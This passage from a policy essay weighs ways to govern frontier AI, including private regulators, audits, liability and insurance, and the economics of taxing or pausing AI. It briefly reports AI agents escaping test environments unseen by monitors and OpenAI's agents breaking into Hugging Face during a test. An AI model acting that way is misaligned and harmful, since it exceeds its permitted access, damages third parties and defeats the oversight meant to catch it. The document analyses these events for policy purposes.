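Governments could also leave most of the technical work to private regulators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets an outcome, such as the highest acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Every developer has to hire one and follow its rules. The private regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the outcome, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails.

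Using private regulators lets officials focus on results instead of writing technical rules. These regulators can also pay engineers more than a government agency can, and change their tests whenever a new model makes the old ones obsolete.

But the government has to be able to measure the outcome. It can count car crashes, but AI catastrophes may be too rare to show which regulators are doing badly. Suppose one private regulator's methods leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's leave 0.1%. Over ten years, the worse one still has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), compared with 99% for the better one. Officials would have to track warning signs that occur more often than catastrophes, such as agents escaping test environments or monitors failing to detect the escapes.

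California has adopted part of this idea. In September 2026, the governor signed two bills that OpenAI had endorsed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability.

The two laws help establish who is fit to inspect a model, but SB 53, California's main frontier law, doesn't require developers to hire an inspector. Much of the demand for inspections will have to come from elsewhere, such as the White House accord or the FRONTIER Act if Congress passes it. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate some protection from lawsuits. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them more reason to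 choose a lenient certifier.

Even an honest auditor may have little to check. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal plan that OpenAI published in June. Its yearly audits would test whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The plan also relies on approved assessors and measurement methods that mostly do not exist yet. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

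That alternative needs enough government staff to finish evaluations on time. In OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five developers each release a model every three months, and one team needs eight weeks per evaluation. The team could finish about six of the year's 20 models, and the other 14 would come out without a completed evaluation. Three teams could finish about 19.

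### Who pays the evaluator?

An experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013 shows how much it can matter who pays an inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent checks put the figure at 59%.

The economists then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Later they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

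The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI audits are also harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, because two competent evaluators may disagree about what a model can do. Still, Anthropic chose and pays Accenture, its outside evaluator, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A state could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the evaluators itself. There are too few qualified evaluators to assign them entirely at random, but the state could at least stop developers from replacing the ones that find problems.

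### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can enforce a standard of care without inspectors. In a negligence case, a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts often compare the company's conduct with that of similar companies, but companies can't escape liability simply by all lowering their standards. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them.

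Courts can also apply older statutes to AI. Wildeford describes a political consultant who used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in phone calls discouraging people from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls.

Older laws are harder to apply to hacking by an AI agent. The main federal hacking law covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that such laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in instead relies partly on a California hacking law. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier. Such evidence could help a plaintiff prove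 carelessness.

The deeper difficulty is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a disaster has probability *p* and causes damage *H*, and the company has assets *A*, then even perfect courts make it expect to pay only

p × min(H, A)

Suppose a company has $50 billion in assets, and a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to society but saves the company only $0.5 billion in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the company would lose money by adopting it. A high market value changes this less than one might think, because investors would sell the shares after such a disaster.

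Insurance can make a careless company pay more before an accident happens. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. American boiler insurers began doing this in the 19th century, when boiler explosions were common. They had thousands of boilers to learn from, but AI insurers have little experience with any new model. One flaw in a popular model could also harm many customers at once. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Making insurance compulsory would help only with damage up to the policy's limit.

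The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents, to charge companies for the risk of disasters for which nobody could collect. Suppose the same company has a careless practice that each year has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The company could not pay $950 billion of the larger loss, and a 0.1% chance of that shortfall is an expected loss of $950 million a year. Since the smaller accident would happen about once every ten years, a court would have to add $9.5 billion each time to charge the company for that risk.

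That is 95 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so Congress or the courts would have to change the law first. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. For the largest risks, liability probably works better alongside a rule that can stop a model than in place of one.

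### Does voluntary practice mature into law?

Supporters of voluntary commitments, such as Wildeford, expect company policies to become joint commitments and eventually law, as airlines' practices did. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) similarly treats the White House accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

Private flying clubs issued pilots' licences before American law required them. Aviation companies then lobbied for the federal law of 1926 because they thought too few people would fly until flying was safer.

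Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a regulator leaves technical work to the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. FAA officials had not fully understood a new flight-control system that contributed to both crashes. Congress later tightened the agency's supervision of manufacturers' employees, but by then aviation had had almost a century to develop its oversight.

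The usual objection is that AI moves too fast for this sequence. In September, less than two years after a House task force on AI issued its report, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had helped make its proposals obsolete.

Yet one voluntary practice quickly became law. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and California began requiring large developers to publish one in January 2026. OpenAI now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules and Congress later makes them national. Khan warns that this plan, like the FRONTIER Act, could displace state rules before the federal ones work.

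California's law came two years after OpenAI's framework, which was quick compared with aviation but slow for AI. At METR's post-2023 doubling time, the length of tasks AI could complete grew about 50-fold over that period. Publishing a framework was also fairly easy, and the leading companies already did it. Anthropic withdrew its more demanding pledge to pause after less than two and a half years, before any legislature had made it law.

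## Would slower deployment leave people better off?

A law or agreement that slows AI is worth having only if the delay does more good than harm, and that depends on whether it slows *development*, *release* or *adoption*. A pause in training slows development, so new capabilities exist later. Project Glasswing slowed release, so fewer people could use a capability that already existed. A tax on automation would slow adoption, so employers would take longer to reorganise work around capabilities they could already use.

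### Why speed matters to workers

Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation, and 4% of them leave each year to retire or change jobs. Employers stop hiring, and AI reduces the number of workers they need by 40%. If that reduction takes ten years, about 66,500 people remain by the end (100,000 × 0.96^10). Employers need only 60,000, so about 6,500 people lose their jobs. If it takes two years, about 92,000 remain, and about 32,000 lose their jobs.

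These figures assume that employers make all the cuts at the end. If demand falls evenly and they dismiss surplus workers every year, the totals are about 7,200 and 32,800. For employers to avoid dismissals altogether, the decline would have to take about twelve and a half years.

The slow decline is much easier on people who already have these jobs, but not on people who want one. In the slow case, employers hire nobody for ten years. In the fast case, they start hiring again after two years and take on 2,400 people a year to replace those who leave, or about 19,000 over the remaining eight years. Some of the dismissed workers would compete for those openings, but newcomers would have a chance. Slower adoption therefore shifts part of the harm from current workers to young people, who already seem to have fared worst in American payroll data. It helps both groups only if other occupations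 are hiring.

### Taxing automation while workers move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, work out how heavily a government should tax a technology that replaces workers. In their model, a machine arrives that can do certain jobs, and it keeps getting cheaper. People in those jobs can't earn more than the machine costs, so their wage is

w = (1 + τ) / A

where *A* is the machine's productivity and τ is the tax rate. If *A* rises from 1 to 1.25, the wage falls from 1 to 0.8, but a 10% tax brings it back up to 0.88. Each year, some of the workers find jobs elsewhere, where wages rise because the machine makes the economy richer. The tax supports people who haven't moved yet, so the government phases it out as they leave.

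A small tax does little damage because it mainly prevents uses of the machine that were barely worthwhile. It also raises money, which the government shares out equally. Slower technical progress would support the same wages, but it would make every use of the machine more expensive and raise no money.

Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to the automation of routine American jobs, such as clerical and factory work. By 2007, the wages of people who had held such jobs in 1985 had grown 16% less than those of similar workers. The model reproduces that gap only if just 2.7% of workers move out of the affected jobs each year. At that rate, ignoring retirement, about three quarters of them would still be in those jobs ten years later.

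The best tax on automation technology would have been 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1% by 2020 at the earliest. Automation reduced the affected workers' welfare by 1–3%, whereas with the tax they would have gained up to 1%. A similar tax on Chinese imports would have helped less, cutting the losses of workers affected by those imports from 9.5–12% to a little under 9%.

The same reasoning applies to reforms. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in the two years from 1990. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that a quarter of the initial tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. Cutting tariffs that quickly would have made sense only if about 20% of displaced workers could change jobs each year, but the actual figure was about 3%.

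The case for the tax depends on the government being unable to tell who lost out because of the technology. If it could identify those people, it could pay them instead of taxing the technology. In practice, governments find this difficult. The United States has a programme for workers displaced by trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to Chinese competition.

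Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower technical progress in the case of either automation or Chinese imports, even without a tax. This is evidence against slowing AI development to protect jobs, but routine automation spread over two decades. If AI replaced as many workers in two years and governments did nothing, their theory does not determine whether slower progress would help. Their model also assumes that technology improves at the same rate regardless of how many firms use it. If AI companies learn from their customers, a tax on use would slow development too.

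### When workers can't borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax shifts income towards people who need it more. In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), Beraja and Zorzi argue that slowing automation can make sense even for a government that doesn't care about redistribution.

Displaced workers earn least soon after losing their jobs, and most can't borrow much against their future wages, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar later. Firms don't consider this when they decide when to automate. Suppose an investment reduces wages by $100 this year and produces $108 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, the $108 is worth about $103 today, so the firm invests. But a worker who is struggling to pay rent might need $120 next year to make up for losing $100 now. She would be worse off even if she received the entire $108.

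Beraja and Zorzi's working paper estimates that the best policy would raise welfare by 4%. The gains remain important even when the government provides generous social insurance. Beraja and Zorzi, like Lehr and Restrepo, favour slowing adoption temporarily, so the two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Beraja and Zorzi's result depends on the borrowing limit. If displaced workers could borrow cheaply, or if the government gave them enough money early on, firms' timing would no longer be wrong for this reason.

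*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost that firms ignore. When a firm replaces workers, those people buy less from every firm, including its rivals. If automating a task reduces total demand by ℓ and there are *N* similar firms, the firm itself bears only ℓ/*N* of that. The best tax per automated task charges it for the rest:

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose each automated task saves a firm 0.5 and reduces demand by 0.3, and tasks get steadily harder to automate as firms automate more. With five firms and a cost parameter of 1, each firm automates 44% of its tasks (0.5 − 0.3/5). A tax of 0.24 per automated task cuts this to 20%, which is best for the firms as a group. This argument holds only if lost wages reduce total spending. If owners and newly hired workers spent as much as the dismissed workers did, the loss of demand would be zero and so would the tax. The tax office would also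 have to measure how much each firm had automated, although records of AI purchases might help.

Such a tax may not raise much money for the workers it is meant to help. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to stop automation collects nothing, because there is no automation left to tax. A government that wants to slow adoption and pay for retraining therefore needs another way to fund the retraining.

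Economists also disagree about when to start taxing AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones, which could happen soon. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government should instead tax AI from the start of the disruption, and phase the tax out sooner if it makes people less willing to change jobs.

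### Waiting to learn about a disaster

Job losses from AI are easier to predict than whether it will have disastrous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows whether it will have such uses.

In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may find it impossible to remove language models even if these clearly harm learning. If both technologies suit a sector equally well, society should adopt the new one there when

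Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output today, where *Q_O* and *Q_N* are what the old and new technologies produce in a year. The product μλη is the yearly chance of a disaster that the sector can't escape, where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive and η is the probability that the sector is stuck. The bracket is the long-run loss, where δ is the yearly damage per unit of the new technology's output, *g_O* and *g_N* are the growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

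Suppose the new technology produces 1.5 while the old one produces 1, a disaster does twice as much damage as the technology produces, and μλη is 0.5% a year. With a discount rate of 5% and 1% growth in the old technology, the result depends on how fast the new one grows:

| Growth of the new technology | Extra output now | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.50 | 0.38 | Adopt |
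| 4% a year | 0.50 | 0.88 | Wait |

The case for delaying a technology is stronger when it advances faster. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Every year without a disaster is a reason to think one is less likely. If people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one reduce that chance to about 8%. Society should therefore adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, then expand slowly, and faster as it becomes more confident. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. They might even start with the wrong sectors, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that is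 disastrous for a democracy. Taxing each sector differently would correct this. If that is impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that sectors cannot always switch back. If they could, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was better. The second is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few of them use the technology. This is plausible for hacking, which a small group of experts can test, but much less so for emotional dependence on chatbots, which became apparent only once many people were using them. If people learn about a danger only through use, they need to adopt the technology gradually, because they would learn very little during a complete halt.

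### What would a delay cost?

Delay also makes people wait longer for any benefits AI brings. The research group Penn Wharton, whose forecast the CCIA used, expects AI to raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035. If AI's benefits reached everyone a year late, each year would have only the gain forecast for the year before. The total loss through 2035 would equal the gain forecast for that year, which is about $450 billion in a $30 trillion economy, or $1,300 per American.

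A pause in frontier training would probably cost less than this at first, because businesses could still adopt existing models, which many have hardly begun to do. But the forecast is for AI that improves the economy modestly. If future models would do much more, delaying them would cost much more.

Health could matter more than income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%. In a country of 340 million people, this would prevent 1.7 million deaths a year, so even a short delay would mean many more deaths. Jones chose the figure to see how it would affect his results, not because he had evidence that AI would achieve it. New medicines would also still have to go through clinical trials. If trials are already the bottleneck, a one-year delay in getting more drug candidates would delay treatment by less than a year.

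### How much risk is a richer future worth?

Jones compares such benefits with the risk that AI kills everyone. In his simpler model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by a rate *g* each year but also brings a yearly chance δ of extinction. (Here δ is a probability, not damage.) Society should keep using AI until

v(c) = g/δ

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans act as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is currently about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10, and using AI is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, and society should not use AI at all. Jones admits that he made up both risks, so the useful result is how much depends on a difference that nobody can measure.

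The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, doubling anyone's consumption improves their life by the same amount, however rich they are. In that case, if AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should use it for 40 years, raising consumption to 55 times its starting level and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

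At γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises much faster with wealth. It equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so it reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. Society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. People who are poor today would be willing to accept more risk, since extra income would benefit them more.

In Jones's second model, the risk comes once, when society adopts AI, rather than every year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

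| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption hardly changes how much extinction risk is acceptable, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer lives make a huge difference, because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction. Caring more about future generations makes society more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more people stand to lose. But if AI does lengthen lives, that concern can justify a risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

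That last figure is a good reason to distrust the model as a guide to policy. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people disagree. It also allows only two choices, using AI or never using it, though Jones notes that waiting may be better if the danger can be reduced in the meantime. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends his work, adds the option of a pause. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, its results showed that some pause was best for certain parameter values.

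### Could going faster be safer?

Jones assumes that society is safe without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* because the world already has nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses. Halting technological development is therefore also risky, and new technology might reduce the danger.

In the basic model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is the yearly risk at each stage of technology multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all stages. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk. If that takes 20 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%, but moving twice as fast lowers it to about 10%. If humanity stays at that stage forever, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

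This argument works only if safer technology lies ahead. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people usually assert that it does without defending the claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by arguing that richer societies spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk might then rise and later fall as countries grow richer, as some kinds of pollution have. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. This finding is an argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI should improve faster than it does now.

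The argument also requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve independently, dividing the risk by the square of time. Humanity can survive in the long run if the danger from technology grows more slowly than linearly with time. For instance, if it grows with the square root of time, the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If it grows faster than linearly, the chance is zero.

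Software security currently looks more like the counterexample, because AI finds flaws much faster than volunteers can patch them. Faster AI research would widen the gap unless it also sped up patching.

The model also leaves out dangers that come from introducing a technology rather than from having it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of new models. If each new model carries a fixed risk of such an accident, faster progress only makes the accidents happen sooner. But if haste makes each test more dangerous, faster progress also increases the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can be harmful in such cases, or when policy fails badly enough, which could happen if companies cut precautions to win a race.

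A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, questions whether the argument holds if advanced AI is extremely dangerous and the world is still fairly safe today. In that case, the safer choice depends on the length of time considered. Suppose staying where we are carries a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, while reaching safety takes ten years at 5% a year. Over a century, staying put is much safer, with a 10% chance of catastrophe compared with 39%, and the two risks become equal only after 500 years. In this example, a delay of a few years adds little risk, and it could be very valuable if people used it to make the dangerous stage less dangerous. The post also suggests spending more on safety while leaving growth alone, which would avoid the choice between speed and delay.

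### Does anyone use the time?

Jones's second model can be used to estimate roughly how much a pause must reduce extinction risk to make up for delaying AI's benefits. With γ = 2, 10% growth from AI and a 4% chance of extinction, using AI now is just worthwhile. If society waits two years and the risk stays at 4%, people are slightly worse off because they get the benefits later. The pause breaks even if it reduces the risk to about 3.8%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the pause has to reduce the risk to about 2.8%, so safety researchers would have to achieve a reduction about five times as large in the same two years.

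What has to happen during a delay depends on its purpose. To control AI better, researchers need access to the newest models during the delay, which Amodei's proposed waiting period would allow. To prevent cyberattacks, someone has to pay people to review flaws, write patches and update old equipment. Workers need income support soon after they lose a job and training for occupations that are hiring, and beginners need a way to gain experience.

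Biologists used an early pause well. In July 1974, a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on how to contain such experiments, and most of the work could resume under those precautions. The US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The pause had a narrow purpose, relatively few laboratories had to change their work, and the scientists knew what they needed to settle before they could start again.

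Trade policy offers a less encouraging example. In 1995, rich countries began phasing out their import quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years to give their industries time to adjust. But governments left most of the restrictions that mattered until the end, so the change was sudden despite the long delay. When the quotas expired in January 2005, Chinese exports surged, and within the year both the European Union and the United States had negotiated new limits with China.

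OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more like the biologists' pause because they had a narrow technical purpose. The months of restricted access to Mythos Preview mostly helped organisations that already had staff to make repairs, such as Mozilla.

The EU postponed its rules on stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, which gives the experts who write the technical standards more time to finish them. Employers can use the delay to train the people who will oversee those systems, although the EU also relaxed employers' duty to teach staff about AI when it postponed the rules.
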